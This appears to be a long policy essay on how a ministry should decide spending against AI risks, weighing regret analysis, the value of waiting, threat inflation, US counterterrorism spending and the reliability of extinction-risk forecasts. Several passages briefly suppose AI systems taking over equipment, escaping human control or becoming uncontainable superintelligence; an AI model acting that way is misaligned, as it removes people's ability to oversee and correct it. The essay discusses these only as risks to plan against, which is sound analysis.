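Regret is a common measure of robustness. It is how much worse an option turns out than the best option in the same future. Suppose the ministry can buy either general hardening, such as divided networks and backups, or a system designed to stop one specific catastrophic attack. The table shows hypothetical losses, including the cost of the defence, in units of £100 million, with regret in brackets.

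| Option | No serious attack | AI-enabled crime | Specific catastrophic attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0 (0) | 20 (12) | 20 (15) | 15 |
| General hardening | 1 (1) | 8 (0) | 14 (9) | 9 |
| Specialised system | 2 (2) | 22 (14) | 5 (0) | 14 |

If the threat is AI-enabled crime, hardening gives the lowest loss, 8. The specialised system doesn't help against crime, so the ministry would lose 22, a regret of 14. Hardening is never more than 9 worse than the best option, so an official who wants to keep the largest possible regret small should choose it, and can do so without estimating how likely any of the three futures is.

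That last feature is also the weakness. Suppose the two kinds of attack are equally likely and the chance that one of them happens is *x*. The average loss is then:

no spending = 20*x*

general hardening = 1 + 10*x*

Hardening has a lower expected loss than doing nothing only if *x* is above 10%. An official who thinks *x* is 5% expects to lose 1 by doing nothing and 1.5 by hardening, and the regret table doesn't show that this official is wrong.

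As in break-even analysis, though, officials only have to agree on whether the chance is above 10%, not on its exact value. Lempert recommends this use of cost-benefit analysis in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014). He suggests that analysts identify which disagreements change the ranking, then look for actions that do well under most of the competing views.

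The choice of scenarios is a bigger difficulty. If the catastrophic attack is worse than officials first thought, the losses in its column might be 60, 54 and 5. The largest regrets become 55 for no spending, 49 for hardening and 14 for the specialised system, so the specialised system now has the smallest. The rule would select it even if the chance of that attack were one in a million, because likelihood plays no part in the calculation. If officials compare average costs instead, and crime has a 20% chance, the specialised system beats hardening only when the catastrophic attack is more than about 7% likely.

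Anyone who wants a particular defence can therefore add a sufficiently terrible scenario that only their defence would prevent. To stop this, officials have to exclude some scenarios as too far-fetched, which means they make a rough judgement about probability when they draw up the table.

The table also assumes that the ministry can buy only one defence. If it can afford both, and they work as well together as they do apart, the losses are 3, 10 and 6 in either version. The largest regret falls to 3, far below that of any single purchase. But the decision to buy both still depends on the probabilities. Judged by average cost, adding the specialised system to hardening is worthwhile only if the chance of the catastrophic attack is above 20% with the original losses, or above 4% with the larger ones.

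### Benefits on an ordinary day

Defences are much easier to justify when they recover part of their cost even if no serious AI attack occurs. One example is patching, or installing the fixes that software makers release. In May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry disrupted hospitals in England through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Prompt patching would have protected the hospitals, and it would also protect them from an AI agent that searches for known flaws. But patching can cause harm too. The computer outage of July 2024 came from a faulty update that computers had installed automatically. Hospitals can try each update on a few machines first, though that leaves the others exposed for longer.

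Disease surveillance has ordinary uses too. In 2022 sewage sampling in London found poliovirus, although no doctor had diagnosed a case of polio there, and health officials offered children extra vaccine doses. The same sampling sites could help detect an engineered virus, but only if laboratories look for unfamiliar genetic material as well as the viruses they already test for. That broader testing costs more, so detecting an engineered virus would require some spending beyond what ordinary surveillance needs.

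A ministry can include these ordinary benefits in a break-even calculation. On its own, the £60 million hospital plan has to lower the chance of a £10 billion loss by 0.6 percentage points to repay its cost. If it also prevents everyday outages that would cost £4 million a year for ten years, those savings cover £40 million of the cost, and the plan has to lower the chance of the loss by only 0.2 percentage points. The everyday savings are also much easier to estimate than the catastrophic loss.

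If the everyday savings came to £80 million, the plan would be worth buying even if the AI risk were ignored. One reason the hospitals might not have bought it already is that the benefits of resilience spread across many organisations, so each has too little incentive to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome worry about AI finally leading governments to fix such old weaknesses, but they object to relabelling existing dangers as AI risks and then favouring measures aimed only at AI.

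Markets will supply some of these defences. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. But startups need customers, and few customers will pay for protection that is useful only in a catastrophe.

### Dangers that general defences may miss

Ministers who judge defences by how often they help will, like customers, buy a lot of protection against frequent, moderate harms and little against rare, terrible ones. Dividing hospital computer networks to contain cyberattacks, for example, would not slow an engineered biological virus. Recovery and adaptation, two of the four functions of resilience, depend on enough people and institutions surviving to carry them out.

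Some defences also undermine each other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that containing a superintelligence would require central control over AI, but think that protecting against people who misuse AI requires making it widely available. No policy on access to powerful models protects well against both threats, so a government has to decide which worries it more.

Supporters of resilience can reply that a broad plan may include narrow defences. Robust decision making is meant to identify futures in which a plan fails. If one of those is an engineered pandemic, the ministry can add DNA screening to its backups. Buterin's list of ways an AI might take over can help planners find such gaps too. This is a good reply for dangers that planners can describe, but a superintelligent system might use a method nobody listed, which is also a problem for capability-based planning.

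The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time to build all these defences, since human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. To gain time, he would first rely on legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give a hospital, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies.

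Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and the defences would have to be ready by then. In effect, he concedes that general resilience can't deal with the worst case unless something else slows AI down. He argues that merely having the ability to pause would do developers little harm, which would make it a low-regret investment. But one country's spending can't secure it, because it works only if the countries that make and run the chips agree to it.

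## The case for spending less or waiting for evidence

Every approach so far has the ministry spending money on defences, but some people would rather it kept most of the £100 million, at least for now. They may accept that AI poses risks, but they think that the money may do more good elsewhere, that new evidence may change the decision, and that the people who describe a danger often gain when a government pays to prevent it.

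### Better uses for the money

The opportunity cost of a purchase is the value of the best alternative use of the money. If £20,000 of ordinary medical treatment gives a patient one more year of good health, the ministry's £100 million would buy 5,000 such years for patients whom doctors could identify. A defence can be worth more than it costs, and so pass a break-even test, but still do less good than the treatment would have.

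A defence can do harm that doesn't appear in its budget. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, cite an estimate that new security at American airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 made flying so much slower and more expensive that many people drove instead, causing at least 500 extra road deaths a year. By their count, Islamist extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide, outside war zones, in the years after the attacks. The comparison is a little unfair, since the security may have prevented other deaths. Making hospital nurses log in again every few minutes also takes up time that doesn't appear in the security budget.

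People who take a danger seriously should also care about opportunity cost, because a bad defence uses up money that could pay for a good one. Mueller and Stewart (2014) report in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* that air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's entire counterterrorism work, and they think these measures barely reduce the risk. Someone afraid of terrorism would have wanted that money moved to the FBI.

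### What waiting is worth

The value of waiting is what a buyer gains by keeping the money until new information arrives. It can be large even when buying now looks worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a screening system costs £50 million and would prevent £200 million of losses if a certain danger is real, which has a 30% chance. Buying it today is worth £10 million on average:

0.3 × £200 million − £50 million = £10 million

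Now suppose a year of research would settle whether the danger is real, and that if it is, the delay would let £20 million of the losses happen. The ministry would buy the system only if it turned out to be needed:

0.3 × (£180 million − £50 million) = £39 million

Waiting is worth almost four times as much as spending now because the ministry avoids a 70% chance of wasting £50 million. Waiting stops being the better choice only if the delay allows more than about £117 million of the losses to occur.

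If nobody learns anything from the research during the year, the ministry faces the same odds with less left to save, and its average gain falls to £4 million. The argument therefore supports paying for tests while holding back the rest of the money, but it doesn't justify cutting both.

A ministry that waited for the laboratory trial of novices would have learned something useful. Waiting does more harm for encryption and for defences that take years to build, such as divided hospital networks.

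### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) uses a definition by the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who define it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Because it requires an attempt, this definition leaves out advisers who overestimate a danger by mistake, although their advice has the same effect on a budget.

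Their leading example is the case American officials made for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials spoke of "weapons of mass destruction", which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although nuclear weapons are vastly more destructive than the others. Grouping them let officials invoke the horror of nuclear weapons when the likelier threat was chemical or biological ones. Officials also told reporters anonymously that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The *New York Times* printed the claim, and Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper on television. Experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

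Brito and Watkins see the same habits in American warnings about cyberattacks. In 2008 a commission of politicians, security consultants and industry representatives declared that the country was losing a battle "fought mainly in the shadows". Part of its evidence was that outsiders probed the Defense Department's computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare a probe to checking whether a door is locked, which even an unskilled intruder can do and which isn't a break-in.

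They also described how spending on cyber defence gave many people a financial interest in the threat staying large. Communities in 18 states competed to host the Air Force's new Cyber Command, and one city in Louisiana began building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. The command went to Maryland, where local firms expected $15 billion to $30 billion of spending over five years.

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, called the subject worth debating but Brito and Watkins's conclusions wrong. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, the kind of attack for which they had found no public evidence. But engineers restored power within hours, which fit Brito and Watkins's prediction that societies would recover quickly from any probable cyberattack. They were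 right that the evidence was thin in 2011, but that gave the public a reason to ask for more evidence and little reason to conclude that the danger was small.

Their own remedy is to ask for evidence that outsiders can verify, separate the threats from one another, and compare the costs and benefits of each response. With two additions, that gives a ministry a usable way to tell inflation from an honest warning:

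- Somebody who gains nothing from the spending can examine the evidence. If it has to stay secret, an independent reviewer with security clearance can do so.
- The warning says how likely the harm is, at least roughly, as well as how bad it could be.
- Evidence for one danger doesn't stand in for evidence of another. A wave of ransomware tells the ministry nothing about engineered viruses.
- The proposed purchase would reduce the danger described.
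- The person giving the warning can say what finding would make them withdraw it.

The British government's Zero Energy results do fairly well on this list. As far as the public can tell, the American warning about encryption fails on the first point, though it may still be true. Michael Hayden, who had run the National Security Agency and the CIA, complained in 2011 that officials kept far too much about cyber threats secret, which makes honest warnings look like inflated ones.

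A warning can be true even if the AI developer giving it stands to gain, and developers can also gain by playing down risks. A company that calls its model dangerous also advertises its power and may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, while one that calls its model safe may hope for no rules at all. The ministry therefore can't correct for self-interest simply by discounting every claim.

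### A trillion dollars of homeland security

The fullest attempt to show that a country overspent on a diffuse threat concerns US spending against terrorism after 2001. Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, asked how many attacks the new spending would have to prevent to be worth its cost. They counted $75 billion a year above the level before the September 11 attacks: $50 billion from federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from state and local governments. They left out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Over the decade, the total, including some indirect costs, passed $1 trillion.

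In 2011 they assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public had already cut the risk by 50%, and that the new money had cut it by another 45 percentage points. They considered both figures generous to the government. Then they took a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, put the loss at $100 million, and worked backwards:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

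Mueller and Stewart concluded that the new spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, but this misreads their own formula. On their assumptions, 1,667 attacks would succeed each year if there were no defences at all, and the new spending would stop 45% of those, or 750. They got this right in 2014, and also raised the loss from such a bomb to $500 million, after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing had shown how much a city loses by closing businesses during a manhunt. With that higher loss, the spending has to prevent 150 attacks a year, less than a tenth of the number they first publicised.

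For larger attacks the number is smaller, since it is simply the annual cost divided by the loss from one attack.

| Attack of this size | Estimated loss | How many the $75 billion a year would have to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | $500 million | 150 a year |
| London transport, 2005 | $5 billion | 15 a year |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | About 3 every 8 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 67 years |

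Their conclusion still holds after the corrections. In the 12 years after September 2001, 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States came to light. The attacks killed 19 people. Many of the plotters were inept, and it is very hard to believe that the added spending was preventing an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing every two or three days.

Some of the spending may be justified under this method. Mueller and Stewart find that stronger cockpit doors look worthwhile, and that the FBI's $3 billion a year for counterterrorism would be justified if it prevented 90% of the damage from one attack on the scale of September 2001 every 60 years. They leave readers to decide whether that is plausible.

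*Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017), from the libertarian Cato Institute in Washington, uses a quicker method. It divides $72 billion of federal spending in 2016 by $15 million per life and finds that the spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to be justified. This threshold is too high because it ignores every loss except deaths. In Mueller and Stewart's estimate for the September 2001 attacks, deaths account for only $20 billion of the $200 billion in losses.

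### How officials left out the odds

Mueller and Stewart blame the overspending on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "probability neglect", in which frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. Officials can build the same mistake into a formula. To decide which sites to protect, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) often gave each one up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two. Under this formula, a site with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences but no chance of being attacked scores 80, while a site with 50 points that is certain to be attacked scores 70. If DHS had multiplied the two numbers instead, the first site would have scored zero.

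The department also resisted a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. When Congress's auditors asked for one, DHS agreed that it would be useful but said it would burden the agency's resources. Mueller and Stewart thought a few analysts could have finished it within a year.

The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion about the analysis in its 2010 review of DHS, which Congress had requested. It examined six of the department's models and processes. Those for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were near the state of the art. For the other risks, it found no method good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether the methods were valid or reliable. The model for biological terrorism required far more guesses than experts knew enough to make. Federal grants were supposed to be based on risk, but they were based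 mostly on population.

The review is limited support for restraint because it shows only that DHS didn't know whether its money was well spent. DHS may have spent too little on some dangers. The committee also warned against assigning fixed probabilities to the actions of intelligent adversaries, and Mueller and Stewart's percentages have the same problem. It recommended comparing possible purchases, since one purchase may reduce several risks. That suits the ministry, which has three bids to compare and doesn't need a single score covering every danger in the country.

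### Deterrence and rare extreme attacks

Supporters of the spending reply that there were few attacks because the defences worked. If potential attackers gave up when they saw the guards, a count of known plots misses most of the benefit. Mueller and Stewart answer that a determined terrorist can always find an unguarded crowd, so security mainly deters the half-hearted. They add that few plots appeared in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures existed.

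That second point is good evidence about local amateurs but weaker evidence about organised groups abroad. Mueller and Stewart themselves report that, according to the chief planner of the September attacks, the hardest part was getting his men into the United States, so border controls were a real obstacle to the most dangerous attackers. But those controls existed before the attacks, which makes them a better argument for the old spending than for the new.

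Another reply is that one enormous attack could outweigh decades of small ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) uses a global database to estimate an 11% to 35% chance that at least one attack as deadly as September 2001 would have happened somewhere since 1968. Over about 40 years of records, that works out to one such attack worldwide every 90 to 350 years. The new American spending would have to prevent three every eight years to be worthwhile, so the risk of rare, enormous attacks doesn't justify it either, unless they would be much worse than the one in 2001.

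Estimates vary widely because very large attacks are rare, so they are least reliable for the events that would do most to justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart sensibly argue that fear of a nuclear bomb in New York is a reason to spend money on stopping terrorists from getting one, not on guarding thousands of ordinary buildings. By the same reasoning, an official worried about engineered viruses would choose DNA screening over better hospital passwords.

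Some of their evidence is weaker. They note that insurers charged about $9,500 a year to cover a $303 million property against terrorism, which implies odds of an attack below 1 in 30,000. But the federal government had agreed to bear part of the largest losses, so insurers could charge less than the full risk required. People who apply this method to AI also have a much shorter record to work from than four decades of bombings.

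### Two tests of preparedness

The software repairs made before the year 2000 show how hard it is to judge afterwards whether a defence was needed. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem. Almost nothing happened on 1 January 2000, but that would have been true whether the repairs had prevented failures or had been unnecessary.

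The best way to judge whether the spending on the Y2K bug was needed is to look at countries that did less. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea started late and spent little, yet also had few problems. He concluded that much of the spending in English-speaking countries was wasteful, and that many organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. Defenders of the repairs reply that the countries that spent less relied less on old software and benefited from corrected programs that American companies had already paid for. Both sides are probably right about some systems. Waiting for things to break is a reasonable plan for a payroll system, but it was a terrible one for a hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had properly corrected. The computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received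 wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

Unlike people preparing for AI risks, the software engineers who prepared for Y2K knew the date and cause of the failure, and could test a repair by setting the clock forward.

A warning that looks inflated can make a country less willing to prepare for the next danger, even if the warning was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. During the swine flu outbreak of 2009, France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but used only a small fraction of them, because the disease was milder than officials had feared. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, was mocked as wasteful. Over the following decade France let its reserve of face masks shrink from well over a billion to little more than 100 million, and it ran short when Covid arrived in 2020. Several decisions contributed to the shortage, but the earlier ridicule may have made officials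 less willing to keep paying for masks.

More money might not have been enough to protect countries from Covid. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking, rated the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both then had far more deaths per head than South Korea, which ranked ninth. Britain's public inquiry later found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans centred on influenza. A country that spends money preparing for the wrong disease, or for a mild version of the right danger, believes it is safer than it is.

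In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with how those counties voted in presidential elections. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If that is even roughly right, elections push governments to spend too little on preparedness.

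The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, describes an opposite incentive. A politician who supports more counterterrorism can never be proved wrong, because he can credit the measures for a quiet year and cite an attack as a reason for more of them. A politician who wants to spend less gets the blame for the next attack. Fear could explain why the two findings differ, since few people think about flood walls in a dry year, but many people were thinking about terrorism in 2002. By that reasoning, governments will underspend on defences against AI until the first disaster that people can picture, and may then overspend on preventing a repeat of it.

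### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting when AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too soon can entrench measures that don't work, and that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They don't say which mistake to prefer.

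Public spending can become entrenched. A grant is easier to cancel than a law, at least on paper, but by the time anyone discovers that it isn't working, a town that benefits from it may be well organised to defend it.

Two groups of researchers, both with members who helped write the 2026 safety report, have argued in print about how much evidence policymakers should demand. In their 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is irreplaceable but fear that a high standard of proof will lead governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They recall that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also hold much of the relevant information and can decide what to publish, so a government that waits for proof may depend on the companies to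 release it. The three researchers therefore argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do it, such as requiring developers to document their systems and report incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science* the same year, put more weight on basing policy on scientific understanding and keeping hype out of it. But they too want policy to help produce evidence faster. They recommend encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about safety, protecting outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitoring harm once people are using a system.

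The two groups largely agree on what to do first. Either list would lead the ministry to fund the bid for testing new models before the other two, and the arithmetic of waiting supports that, because tests cost little compared with a wrong purchase. The groups disagree about who has to prove what in the meantime. Casper and colleagues argue that a gap in the evidence may result from companies' choices, so it shouldn't count in the companies' favour. That seems correct where a developer could easily have run a test and didn't, but it is less convincing for dangers that nobody yet knows how to test, because the lack of evidence then doesn't help the ministry judge the danger either way.

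The debate is mainly about rules for companies, which can cost the government little and developers a great deal. But when the ministry buys a defence, taxpayers bear the loss if the danger turns out to be imaginary. That is a reason to ask for somewhat better evidence before making a large purchase than before demanding information.

### When security talk lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China and of "existential" risk is weakening safety standards for dangerous machines. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and they object to this weakening of standards rather than to the amount of money spent.

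Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found the formal study of technological risk. Starr held that experts should estimate how large a risk is, and that society, through its elected institutions, should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. He proposed this during an actual arms race, so Khlaaf and Myers West see no excuse for dropping such limits now. They complain that AI companies and AI safety organisations are both estimating the risks and deciding how much is acceptable, and are using engineering terms such as "safety case" for much looser checks. If militaries then install AI systems that would fail the older standards, enemies can exploit the flaws, so a policy meant to strengthen national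 security weakens it.

This applies to defensive spending because many of the defences on sale are AI systems. A hospital might buy software that automatically detects intruders and disconnects infected machines. If officials rush the purchase because attackers have AI too, perhaps nobody will check how often the software would disconnect a ventilator by mistake.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they treat warnings about extinction mainly as a pretext for moving faster, because many of the people who give those warnings want development to slow down. Starr's limit also supports those people more than Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge. The estimates that Shulman and Thornley borrowed put the average American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at nearly 0.06% a year, almost six times Starr's upper limit. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such estimates as speculative, and they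 may be right, but anyone who accepts both the estimates and Starr's limit would have to conclude that AI is already too dangerous.

### Harm that is happening now

Other critics worry that a focus on distant catastrophes takes attention and money from people whom AI is hurting today, for example through fraud, biased decisions or faked sexual images. The safety report is a small example. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. They said that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, would cover wider concerns. This division of work is fair if those bodies get the money to do their share.

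Three survey experiments with 10,800 people did not support the objection that attention to AI as a threat to human existence distracts from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that people shown news about the existential threat became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. But a pound spent on DNA screening can't also pay for fraud investigators, so the crowding-out that matters would be in budgets, where a survey can't detect it.

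The ministry also cannot assume that spending on present harms is the safe choice, backed by good data. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, blackmail and sexual imagery made without consent, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. An official who asks for solid numbers before spending on a future pandemic would have to ask for them for these harms too, but those numbers could be collected now because the victims already exist.

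## Whether risk estimates are reliable enough to set budgets

The ministry can count fraud victims if it decides to, but it has no such data for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10% that economists put into their formulas for AI catastrophe are people's guesses, and the budgets calculated from them are worthless if the guesses are.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the fullest case against governments acting on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They think every way of justifying such an estimate to a sceptic fails. They don't object to academics making these forecasts or companies using them.

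### Nothing to count and no theory to calculate from

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. Insurers work out a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for human extinction through AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

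Even a long record doesn't help much in estimating the chance of an event far more extreme than any in it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolates the trend in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, which titotal tells readers not to take very seriously. If the trend line curved slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

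Theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how much rarer the large ones are. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. There is no equivalent theory for AI risks. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people would lose control of it.

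The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show that it deserves trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the more accurate forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

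Those figures assume that the two people answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. That is still far too many to be practical, so the argument holds. Someone who is good at predicting elections may be unable to tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

### What a government can defend to the public

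Narayanan and Kapoor propose that officials who act on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, using an explanation from the forecaster. They think people should ask for the evidence behind a probability of AI catastrophe, just as people would if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Explanations matter most when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others, as restrictions on open-weight models would.

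*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that grants need less justification than restrictions, so its test should be less strict for the ministry's £100 million. But it also warns that a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify raising AI safety budgets by orders of magnitude, which it argues would be very unwise on so little evidence. The hospital bid passes the test easily because hospitals have records of outages. The DNA-screening bid passes only in part. Officials can explain how someone might order a dangerous pathogen and how screening would catch the order, but not why the chance of an outbreak is 0.10% rather than 0.01%.

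One reader of the essay pointed out that a danger may look unlikely only because people expect a defence against it, a problem Davis had seen in military planning. A forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% may be assuming that governments will spend the money the ministry is deciding whether to spend.

### The forecasters' reply

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about risks being "negligible", and readers will disagree about what that means.

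In her example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. Their estimates change by such different amounts because they had disagreed about how likely the attack was.

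The example also contains a mistake that supports Hickman's case. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk the first person claimed. If that person had just said "very unlikely", nobody could have spotted the contradiction.

Risk estimates can still mislead people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

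Hickman's real-world example is the invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. An official could have used those forecasts, but the forecasters got new evidence every week and learned the outcome within three months. Forecasters of extinction get little such evidence, and if it happened, nobody would be alive to score their forecasts. Hickman partly accepts this, and thinks the exact spread of estimates matters less to officials than knowing which events would come before a catastrophe. That is a good reason to fund forecasting, but it doesn't give the ministry a probability to multiply by £10 billion.

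Others reply that if nobody can show that the risk is 5%, nobody can show that it is 0.001% either. A reader made this objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is itself a confident claim about a risk they say nobody can estimate. The reader was happy to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

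This reply doesn't justify assuming a minimum probability for AI risks. In a discussion of *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one version of the argument is that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. titotal describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it humble to give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, and Ed's ignorance was no reason to think the chance was at least 5%. Ignorance about AI is still a good reason to reject an official's claim that the danger is certainly imaginary and nothing should be funded.

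Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study it, and one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That seems fair for a ban but less so for a budget, since an official who turns down a funding bid is also relying on a judgement about how likely the threat is.

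### What forecasters got right and wrong

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in particular dangers. They were offered money for persuading one another, but after months of trying, few had changed their minds. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. A ministry that spent in proportion to the risk would spend about eight times as much if it used the experts' median rather than the superforecasters'.

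The wording of a question can affect a risk estimate far more than the choice of experts. titotal quotes an experiment with 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament. When asked for a percentage, the median participant put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Trained forecasters are probably less suggestible, but a ministry shouldn't base anything on a public survey of this kind.

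The tournament also asked about nearer events, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%, to the results that AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The worst miss was on the olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then.

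Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far too hopeful about cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. People with the best scores were no more or less worried about extinction than people with the worst. The scores therefore give little reason to think the specialists are also right about extinction.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025, the median expert on a standing panel expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score represents only five problems out of 15, so the jump is less dramatic than it sounds.

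A later forecast by the same panel may also prove too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left.

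Some forecasts have held up better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close on most of the tests it covered. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Hacking is the ability that matters most to the ministry's hospital plan.

We can't tell from any of this who is right about catastrophes, because a catastrophe takes more than a capable AI system. Someone has to misuse the system or it has to do harm unprompted, the defences have to fail, and the damage has to spread too far to contain. Two people could agree about next year's benchmark scores while one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 10,000.

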